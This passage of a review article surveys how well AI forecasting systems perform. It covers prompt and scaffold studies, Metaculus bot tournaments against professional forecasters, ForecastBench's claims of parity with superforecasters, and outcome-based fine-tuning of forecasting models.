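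Chen and colleagues also ran the six scaffolds on GLM-5.1 to forecast the 2026 Nobel Prizes, and published Branchus's forecasts before the announcements. In physics, the total squared error ranged from 1.130 for Branchus to 1.215 for OpenClaw. Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Pro, scored 1.064 and 1.317 without these scaffolds. A forecaster who named nobody would have scored 1.0 and beaten all of them. They emphasise that only Branchus listed the winner, Francis Halzen, but it did so in one of three runs and gave him a 1% chance.

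### Changing only the prompt

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest change a small team can make. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models. The control prompt only asked for a probability, and each of the others made one change, such as telling the model to reason step by step or to watch for overconfidence.

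The best prompt, which asked the model to think in terms of frequencies, lowered the Brier score by 0.014. Asking it to start from how often similar events had happened lowered the score by 0.011. None of the improvements was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts. Two prompts made the score clearly worse: asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which the model starts from a prior probability and updates it on the evidence, raised it by 0.030, and having the model propose several answers, evaluate them and select one raised it by 0.033.

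Both harmful prompts moved the forecasts further from 50%. With the Bayesian prompt, the average forecast was 19.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. The models had no search tool, and some questions, such as whether an interest rate would be higher a week later, were close to coin flips. On those questions, a forecast further from 50% was probably just a more confident guess.

Changing the model didn't do much either, with the four models ranging from 0.208 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 0.227 (Llama 3.1 405B). In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, but again no prompt reliably helped.

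However, the test could have missed useful gains. The standard error on each prompt's effect was about 0.0055, so with this many prompts, an improvement had to reach roughly 0.016 to be distinguishable from noise. Alur and colleagues gained 0.004 from averaging ten runs and 0.006 from recalibration, and this test would probably have detected neither.

Metaculus' June 2025 paper *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* describes a wider search over prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts, and a program scored each on 112 questions. Gemini then altered and combined the best five to produce 25 more, and the process repeated until 100 prompts had been tried. Metaculus then tested the best few on 230 new questions.

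To avoid waiting for the questions to resolve, the program treated the human crowd's forecast as the true probability. If c is the crowd's probability and p the bot's, the score is

100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

A forecast of 50% always scores zero. If the crowd gives 80%, a bot scores 27.8 for forecasting 80%, 14.6 for 60% and 7.6 for 95%. A bot therefore scores lower when it differs from the crowd, even if its forecast is more accurate.

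On this measure the crowd scored 38.8. The best optimised prompt raised OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano from −6.4 to 11.7 and the larger GPT-4.1 from 15.0 to 21.5. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, dropped from 20.3 to 18.1 with the better of its two new prompts. The weakest model gained the most, but GPT-4.1-nano with its best prompt still scored lower than GPT-4.1 with the ordinary one. The prompts written for GPT-4.1 also raised the scores of two other OpenAI models but lowered those of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

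The improvement didn't last in live use. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the optimised GPT-4.1 prompt averaged 2.8 points per question over about 350 questions, while the control prompt averaged 4.7. The optimised prompt may have done worse because the optimiser had selected for agreement with the crowd rather than accuracy.

### Adding news

Scaffolds usually supply the model with recent news. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested whether this improves accuracy, using GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six domains, first from the question alone and then with up to ten news snippets from before the date of the question. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

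| Domain | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Each question is worth four points of a model's accuracy in a domain, and all four models read the same snippets, so one misleading article could lower the whole average. The models' written reasoning still shows how news can hurt accuracy. One question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model assumed MATS was an academic programme that usually opens its applications in March, and answered correctly. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and after reading them the model answered no. On another question, headlines about tariffs "likely" to reach 150% turned a correct no into a yes, although no such tariff had taken effect.

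GPT-5 was the only model to improve overall, from 94 correct answers out of 150 to 99. GPT-4.1 went from 99 to 94, Claude from 95 to 92 and DeepSeek from 94 to 88. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant articles, but a gain of five questions is too small to show this.

The Brier scores in this study are harder to trust. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right and still had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the worst possible score would have been 0.34, with 0.25 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one. The prompt asked for a confidence level, but the scoring treated that number as the probability of yes, so a model that was confident in a correct no may have scored badly.

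### Search, reconciliation and recalibration

Karkar and Chopra used the question's text as the search query and passed the results to the model. Alur and colleagues instead varied both the search service and whether the model chose its own queries as it searched. Letting the model choose improved the Brier score by 0.0034 with either service. Moving to the better service improved it by 0.0043 when the queries were fixed and 0.0042 when the model chose them, so the two gains add up. Alur and colleagues think the better service did well because it answered the query directly, while the other returned web pages with little relevant text.

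Reconciling several agents' answers added much less than search did. When Alur and colleagues let a supervisor run new searches to settle disagreements, the useful searches were often to find base rates or to check a claim one of the agents had made.

The full system scored 0.1076 on the 498 ForecastBench questions, where lower is better. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested without the scaffold, scored 0.1221, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.1110. On 1,610 harder questions about politics, economics and technology, the scaffold's advantage over o3 shrank from 0.0145 to 0.0066, and the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price at 0.1106. Those questions came from 322 markets, each at five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 separate questions would.

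All of these were backtests, and Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of the search results contained information from after the forecasting date. A single forecast can draw on dozens of results, so leaks could have affected more than 1.65% of the questions.

Recalibration also improved Alur and colleagues' score, but results elsewhere are mixed. Metaculus applied the same kind of correction to bots' forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments and gained 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, however, multiplying the log odds by √3, as Alur and colleagues did, made the score slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

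The correction can also make a set of forecasts less coherent. If a model gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, the total is 10 points too high. The correction raises the 60% to 67% and leaves the 50% unchanged, so the total becomes 17 points too high. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, squared errors of this kind rose by 61%.

A team can estimate the correction from its own record instead of borrowing a constant. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits a multiplier and a shift to past forecasts, and for ForecastBench it adds a separate shift for each of the nine question sources. To test this, the researchers corrected each forecast with a formula fitted to all the others. Some of the others were forecasts of the same question on different dates, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

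### Strong models writing scaffolds for weaker ones

A strong model can also build the scaffold for a weak one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The tasks came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A typical question depends on whether a character saw an object being moved. Each builder model had 195 sample questions with answers and could revise its scaffold before a person ran it on all 3,900 questions.

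Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini got 49% right. The 57 scaffolds raised that to 76% on average, and the best of them, by GPT-5.5, reached 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 got 62% without a scaffold, so a good scaffold helped more than switching to the larger model. A scaffold designed by people did better still, reaching 94% with both GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were 27 points apart without scaffolds.

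The techniques that worked were mostly ordinary engineering. Every scaffold forced the answers into a fixed format, and almost all of them identified which of the four tests a question came from and handled each test separately. The better scaffolds also had rules for questions that asked for the least likely option, and extracted facts such as who saw what into a structured form. Telling the model to reason step by step made almost no difference. The seven scaffolds that added a checking step scored about 10 points lower than the rest, though weaker builders may have written them.

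Much of the gain came from bypassing the model. The more questions a scaffold answered with ordinary code, the better it tended to do, with a correlation of 0.72. One scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question in code and got 88% right, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed nothing to that score. This hardly counts as drawing out what GPT-5.4-mini can do, since Opus had worked out how to solve the tests and written the solution as a program. It could do so because many of the questions follow templates, which requests for advice on a strategy or a moral problem rarely do. Even in these tests, accuracy fell to 70% on the questions with the most layers of belief about belief.

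Stronger models benefited less. Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 76% and gained 11 points on average, nearly all on one test where it had been guessing. On the other tests it made fewer errors to begin with, and scaffolds lowered its score in 9 of 20 comparisons.

The quality of the scaffold depended heavily on the model that wrote it. Scaffolds by GPT-5.5 averaged 88%, and those by Grok-0.1 averaged 56%. Scaffolds by Claude Opus 4.7 went from 71% to 86% when Qian and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. The number of times a builder tested its scaffold hardly mattered. GPT-5.4-mini could improve its own score by about 20 points by writing its own scaffold. So better models make scaffolds easier to build, and a small team with access to a strong model can do some of this work without specialist engineers.

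### Short horizons, home advantage and the choice of models

These forecasting experiments use questions that resolve quickly. Chen and colleagues chose a one-day horizon so that they could score forecasts every day, FutureX uses questions about the coming week, and the questions in the prompt study resolved within a month. Over a day or a week, a forecaster gains a lot from finding the latest figure and knowing how much it usually moves. On a question about 2035, the latest figure helps much less, and general reasoning or a good choice of historical comparison may matter more. A scaffold that does best on next-day questions could easily do worse than others on long-range ones, which these experiments don't test.

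Researchers also tend to test their own systems. Chen and colleagues built Branchus, wrote the program that produces the questions, and filled Branchus's library of tips with lessons from that program's questions. They wrote other tips by hand, including lists of useful websites for particular kinds of question. The rival scaffolds used the general-purpose prompts their developers had released and had no practice on the program's questions. Branchus can also combine several separate searches, four in the drug-approval example, which uses more compute than a single run. A fairer comparison would give the rivals the same amount of compute and a few weeks of practice on the same questions.

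The choice of models also affects the result. The four models in the table were all leading models of their time, so the spread between them was bound to be fairly small. Including a much weaker model, such as GLM-4.7-Flash, would probably have widened the spread and made capability look like the bigger limit. Adding a badly designed scaffold would likewise make elicitation look more important. The prompt study has a similar problem, since its four main models all came from 2024 and performed about equally well.

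Live tournaments remove the advantage developers have on their own tests, because someone else writes the questions and the entrants don't know the answers. But entrants usually choose their own models and scaffolds, so it is harder to tell whether the model or the scaffold caused a difference in results. The exception is the bots that Metaculus runs with one shared prompt.

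## Live forecasting competitions

Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024 and now calls the series FutureEval. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the Spring 2026 tournament. From January to mid-April, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it an hour and a half later. The questions were about outcomes nobody knew yet, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The scores are based on 297 questions.

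Sixty-five of the entrants were Metaculus's own baseline bots. Each typically does a single internet search and combines five forecasts made with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt instructs the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Most of these bots differ only in the model, so their scores are a fairly clean measure of the model's contribution, although the shared prompt may suit some models better than others.

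Another 111 bots came from outside developers, who competed for $50,000. The developers could use any model and scaffold, and change either during the season, while Metaculus did not change its own bots. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus picks for their record on its site, answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots couldn't see.

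### Bots against professionals

To compare the two sides, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten Pros and those of ten bots. It picks the bots by their results on the questions that the Pros didn't get, so a bot can't win its place by being lucky on the questions used for the comparison. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what actually happened. Suppose the bots said 60% and the Pros 70%. If the event happens, the bots score about −15. If it doesn't, the bots had given that outcome 40% and the Pros 30%, so the bots score about +29. Zero means the teams did equally well. Unlike the Brier score, this one puts no limit on what a confident mistake can cost.

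| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The bots would average −20 if they gave 41% to every outcome that the Pros gave 50%, and −1.25 if they gave 49.4%.

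The intervals for the first four tournaments are so wide that the bots' true level may not have changed. According to Metaculus, the 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and bots struggled with the numeric and multiple-choice questions added in 2025, scoring −32.9 on multiple choice in the second quarter. The Pros were also getting better at working as a team. By Spring 2026, the bot team led by 3.47 points on numeric questions, though there were fewer than 30 of them.

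The teams may still be unequal even though the difference isn't significant, because the Spring interval allows for a deficit of almost 5 points. The Pros did better on 64% of the Spring questions, but the bots stayed close because they won by larger margins. All ten individual Pros beat every bot in the second quarter of 2025, but only nine did in Spring 2026 and four in the summer.

The improvement of almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and Spring 2026 could have come from better models, better scaffolds, or both. The 2025 bot team included three of Metaculus's baseline bots, running o3 and o4-mini. The 2026 team had no baseline bots, and its members could use both newer models and more elaborate scaffolds.

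Combining bots helped only while the bots were good, because weak forecasters add errors that averaging doesn't cancel. Against the Pros in Spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### Which models do best under the same prompt

Metaculus also scores its in-house bots against one another. In Spring 2026, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort came first with an average peer score of 11.3, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 8.9, GPT-5.2 at 8.6 and o3 at 8.5. The interval for GPT-5.1 ran from 7.2 to 15.5, so the order of these four could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, o3 was clearly the best.

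Somewhat surprisingly, o3 still came fourth of 65 after several newer models had appeared. Newer models evidently don't gain much automatically from a single search and a short prompt. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, came seventh with an optimised prompt, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at its standard setting. The previous autumn, however, GPT-4.1 had done worse with an optimised prompt than with the ordinary one.

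Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, though the comparisons aren't fully independent because they used the same questions. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 6.2 to 8.9 and GPT-5.2's from 6.5 to 8.6. A year earlier, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored better at higher effort, but o3 had scored worse.

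A developer can raise the effort setting by changing one line of code and paying more per question, so the gain counts as elicitation. The setting also affects the model ranking, since GPT-5.1 comes first only at high effort. At its standard setting, it scored below at least eleven other bots, including o3 and two DeepSeek models.

Changing the search service made little measurable difference. Eleven of the Spring 2026 bots ran DeepSeek-R1 with different ways of finding information. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored 3.5 and the one using the news service AskNews scored 3.2, each with an interval extending several points in both directions. AskNews clearly beat only three of the alternatives, and a bot with no search was not one of them. Alur and colleagues found a clear benefit from a better search service in their backtest, and a much bigger test might have found one here too.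 Comparing the bots question by question would also be more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap, because the bots answered the same questions and some of the uncertainty that comes from the questions would cancel out.

All of these bots search once, before the model starts to reason. In the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus also entered a modified bot that could keep searching while reasoning. It came 10th, while the best ordinary baseline bot came 14th.

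### The baseline bots' falling rank

For the first year of the series, a simple bot with a good model could nearly win the tournament. The best baseline bot has since dropped in rank, even relative to the number of entrants.

| Tournament | Rank of the best baseline bot | Position in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 | top 7% |
| Q4 2024 | 6th of 44 | top 14% |
| Q1 2025 | 1st of 45 | top 2% |
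| Q2 2025 | 2nd of 96 | top 2% |
| Autumn 2025 | 14th of 134 | top 10% |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 | top 10% |

In percentage terms, the best baseline bot's rank dropped once, between the second quarter and the autumn of 2025, and then stayed the same, although its raw rank kept falling, from 2nd to 14th to 18th. Its percentage rank was slightly worse at the end of 2024 than in Spring 2026.

But Metaculus's own bots make up much of the field, and most of them finish well below the best one. Counting only outside bots better shows how often a scaffold beat the baseline. In the second quarter of 2025, one of 54 outside bots did so (2%). In Spring 2026, 17 of 111 did (15%). So scaffolds, or the developers who write them, have improved relative to the baseline, though most outside bots still finished behind a bot with one search and a short prompt.

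After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus concluded from these ranks that the model mattered more than the scaffold, but after Spring 2026 it saw a clear shift in how well models could use scaffolds. Both results depend on which models the outside developers ran. In 2025 most of them avoided o3 because it was expensive, so the baseline bot that came second had a better model than most of its rivals. By Spring 2026 the outsiders had the better models. Of the ten respondents to Metaculus's developer survey who had the best results, nine used GPT-5.4, while the best baseline bot ran GPT-5.1.

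In the autumn between those tournaments, 34 of 39 developers surveyed were using a leading model, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concluded that scaffolding choices then made a much larger difference. This is partly because, when everyone has a similar model, any remaining differences must come from something else, even if scaffolds are no more useful than before.

The GPT-4o baseline bot stayed nearly the same for a year. It came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, which is consistent with competitors moving to better models. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet baseline came 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th in the same fields. Relative to the size of the field, it dropped to near the bottom and then recovered to the middle. Ranks are noisy, partly because every late entrant starts with zero points, in the middle of the table.

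### How many months a scaffold is worth

The estimate that good scaffolding is worth nine months comes from Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). In the autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 peer-score points per question more than a baseline bot without one. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the gain by the rate gives the lead time:

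5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months

11 / 0.9 ≈ 12.2 months

Nine months is the middle of that range. The monthly rate looks reasonable, since Metaculus puts the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which came out about 18 months apart, at roughly 16 points.

The gain is less certain because Metaculus picked the five bots after seeing the results, and the best performers in any large field owe their rank to both skill and luck. In Spring 2026, the intervals for the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If a hundred bots were all exactly as good as the baseline, the best five would typically finish between 3.7 and 5.4 points ahead of it by luck alone. Luck could therefore account for a lead at the bottom of the 5-to-11 range but not for one near the top. Real bots differ in skill, so the share due to luck is smaller. If it is 2 points, the range becomes 3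 to 9 points, or about three to ten months.

For Spring 2026, Metaculus chose its ten-bot team using only the questions that the Pros didn't answer. Six of those ten were also among the ten best bots on the 99 questions that the Pros did answer. If their first results had been pure luck, we would expect fewer than one of them to repeat it. The best outside bots are therefore reliably better than the rest, but this can't show whether the reason is their scaffolds or their models.

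Newer models are the next difficulty. Let D be a bot's lead over the baseline in points and g the number of months by which its model is newer. The part of the lead time that belongs to the scaffold is then roughly

D / 0.9 − g

When a bot runs a newer model than the baseline, part of its lead comes from the model rather than the scaffold. If a bot leads by 7 points, or about 7.8 months of model progress, and its model came out four months after the baseline's, the scaffold accounts for only 3.8 months. The autumn 2025 estimate mostly avoids this problem because Metaculus compared bots running GPT-5 with its own GPT-5 baseline. The same calculation for spring 2026 would have to subtract the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1.

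It isn't clear how much to subtract. Under the shared prompt, GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1, so a later release doesn't always bring a gain of 0.9 points a month. Using GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.42 with a bot's results, the highest of any feature in the Spring survey. But Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covers only 48 bots, and none of the 33 features tested was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Developers who switch to a new model within weeks probably also maintain their bots better in other ways.

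Reasoning effort can inflate the estimate as well. If an outside bot runs its model at high effort and the baseline runs at the standard setting, some of the bot's lead comes from the difference in effort. Raising the effort alone added 6.8 points for GPT-5.1, equal to about seven months of model progress, and 2 to 3 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. To measure what its scaffold adds, a team should compare the same model with and without the scaffold at the same effort.

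The published average scores of GreeneiBot2, which won in Spring 2026, and the best baseline bot can't be compared directly. GreeneiBot2's 18.9 points are measured against the whole field, and the baseline bot's 11.3 against Metaculus's other in-house bots. A peer score depends on the opponents. If a bot gives 60% to something that happens, it scores about +18 against rivals who all said 50% and about −15 against rivals who all said 70%. For the same reason, a bot's scores in different seasons can't be compared directly either.

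Score gaps between two bots in the same field are much safer to interpret, because the opponents affect both scores almost equally. The autumn 2025 lead of 5 to 11 points and the gains from reasoning effort are both gaps of this kind.

Other estimates of the lead time fall on either side of nine months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates, without showing a calculation, that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that models running its standard prompt would pass the Pros by mid-2027. The team of ten scaffolded bots was roughly level with the Pros in Spring 2026, which implies a lead of more than a year. But the team pooled the work of ten entrants, which no single developer can do, and the projection assumes that models improve linearly.

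A team that upgrades to each new model will stay nine months ahead indefinitely if its scaffold adds the same number of points every time, but its lead will disappear if new models can do what the scaffold does without it. In the Spring 2026 figures, outside bots kept beating the baseline as models improved, which is some evidence that the lead can last, but two or three seasons are a short record.

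### ForecastBench and the parity finding

ForecastBench, which Alur and colleagues used for their backtest, also runs live. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and Wikipedia statistics, and half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

ForecastBench's main leaderboards closely match the distinction between scaffold and model. Entrants on the tournament leaderboard may use search, fine-tuning, several models or anything else. The baseline leaderboard is for models with a simple prompt and no added tools, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, plans to retire it. ForecastBench's baseline bots get no news and make one forecast, while Metaculus's get a search and make five, so the same model can look much weaker on ForecastBench than on Metaculus.

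*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported that two AI entries tied for second place on the tournament leaderboard, behind the superforecasters. One was an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 that had ordinary search tools and averaged eight forecasts. The other was a pipeline from the company Cassi that wrote sub-questions, filtered articles, ran o3 and GPT-5, and had another model review their reasoning. The newer Grok model, with very little scaffolding, matched older models with a lot of it.

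By July, Cassi's system ranked highest among the AI entries, though the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time. The corresponding probabilities for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute says that its intervals overlap considerably and that the evidence fits parity better than it fits AI systems being more accurate.

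According to the institute, Cassi had changed its pipeline only gradually since January, refining how the system gathers and organises information. That would suggest the improvement came from elicitation, but Cassi runs several models at once, and the announcement doesn't list the ones it was using by July.

### An old human baseline

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the machines have kept improving since then while the human score has stayed the same. It adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, discuss and revise. It also doubts that the market questions are a good test, since one asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which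 anyone with a sports database can estimate.

The people and the latest AI systems answered no questions in common, so the institute has to adjust each score for question difficulty. That adjustment seems sound. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of 423,396 market forecasts, reweighted the superforecasters' results to match the wider mix of questions, and their lead over the market price changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The stronger part of Good Judgment's objection is about the forecasters. People also forecast better with AI help now. Metaculus cites a study of 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made them 24% to 28% more accurate.

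The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until its results replace the old ones, the Metaculus tournaments are the better evidence of parity. Metaculus Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same weeks, and can talk to one another. The gap between Pros and bots in Summer 2026 was 0.26 points.

### Copying the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due, so a system can do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

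Dominus calculates what copying is worth on ForecastBench's published scale, where always answering 50% scores about 50 and a perfect forecaster would score 100 before the difficulty adjustment. These figures are for market questions on 11 August 2026.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submitted the price unchanged | 70.9 |
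| Superforecasters, median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did hardly better than a coin flip. Seeing the price improved their scores by about 16 points, more than three times the gap between the score from copying the price and the superforecasters' score, but they still did worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. A model may look capable on this leaderboard mostly because it was given a good number to start from.

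In a stricter test, Dominus finds that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and that none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price entrants were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Cassi and the superforecasters came out ahead of even that price in uncorrected tests. Dominus reasonably gives these two results more weight than results found by searching through all 527 entries would deserve, because other people had singled them out beforehand.

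Copying market prices therefore doesn't explain why Cassi's system matches the superforecasters, because they had the prices too, and some of them wrote that they had relied on them. It may explain some of Cassi's margin over the price, since a system with a search tool can look up a newer price. Cassi also has a step that compares its forecast with the market and lets a model revise the forecast if the two differ widely. Bastani and colleagues report that this improved the Brier score by almost 0.01. The best models were improving by 0.015 a year at the time, so the gain was equal to about eight months of model progress. The step can't help with a question that no market covers, such as whether a particular charity's new programme will work.

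The *Financial Times* tested an AI forecasting system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions and, by Good Judgment's account, found that it matched the market but did not beat it. The system's explanations mentioned heavy use of market trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, Good Judgment's superforecasters held at 100% for a cut, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90%. The bank did cut rates. This is a good example of an advantage that a system can't get by copying the market, but one meeting is a small sample, and Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, chose it.

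### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which runs each season with about fifty questions. In the Spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In the Summer 2026 Cup, which ended in September, an AI won for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, and that one person built the winner, which finished ahead of four funded start-ups.

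The baseline bots have done less well in the same competition. In the Spring 2026 Cup, the one running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, most of whom answered only a few questions. It was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Preseen, a specialised system, did much better and came third, though it may also have had a better model.

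The Cup's scoring helps explain why scaffolded systems do well. Points build up over the whole time a question is open, so a forecaster who spots a change early and updates at once earns more than one who does so a week later. A program can check every question every day without tiring or taking time off. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs on the website of Ethiopia's election board for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters about the Pope's travel for another. He still considers Cup results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

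The Cup has about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so much of the order at the top is due to luck. Its questions resolve within four months, and its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the newspaper that humans are probably still better at forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

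## Training studies: what fine-tuning on past outcomes adds

The start-up Mantic observes in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, that the most successful tournament bots have run on unmodified models, while their developers have concentrated on gathering information. Mantic then tries fine-tuning. Forecasting suits fine-tuning well because the right answers eventually become known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on past questions, and its forecasts were slightly better than those of OpenAI's much larger o1.

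### How outcomes train a forecaster

The training questions often come from old news. Lightning Rod Labs' *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* gives the example of a January 2025 article about Capital One's plan to buy Discover, another credit card company. One program might use that article to write a question about whether regulators will approve the purchase by 31 March. A second program searches later articles and records what happened. Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models, made the whole training set for its Foresight V3 model this way in a few hours.

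During training, the model sees the question and only news from before the article's date. It reasons in writing, gives a probability, and then starts again from scratch. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used four forecasts per question. Suppose the four are 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happened. Their squared errors are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.235. Training makes the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% forecasts more likely, in proportion to how far each beat the average, and makes the reasoning behind the other two less likely.

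A bad forecast can easily score well on a single question, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Over thousands of questions this luck should cancel out, since honest probabilities get the best Brier scores on average.

GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training, also divides each group's results by their standard deviation. In forecasting, that step encourages overconfidence. Take an event with a true chance of 80%, and compare a forecast of 80% with one of 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast has the smaller error, by 0.03. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast has the larger error, by 0.17. On average the 90% forecast loses:

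0.8 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.17 = −0.01

With only these two forecasts in the group, the division makes both margins the same size. The 90% forecast wins four times out of five, so training pushes the model toward it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the general effect. For a yes-or-no question, the formula implies that training pushes the model toward the true odds multiplied by the odds it currently gives. If both are 4 to 1 (80%), the target becomes 16 to 1 (94%), and it keeps rising as the forecasts rise.

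Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the standard algorithm, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and some were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, although some answers switched to Chinese or turned into gibberish. The later studies in this section all leave out the division.

The choice of reward also affects how well a model forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used questions without fixed options, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model had to give a name and a probability. When it was rewarded only for correct names, as Branchus was rewarded only for correct top choices, its probabilities became worse than having none. When it was rewarded only on the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the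 time, because an unsure guess earned little reward even when it was right. Adding the two rewards together cut these "Unknown" answers to about 4% and gave the best accuracy.

### Results against untuned models

The table gives each model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Turtel and colleagues think o1 probably has 10 to 100 times as many parameters as their model.

| Study | Parameters | Training questions | Before | After | Untuned rival |
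|---|---|---|---|---|---|
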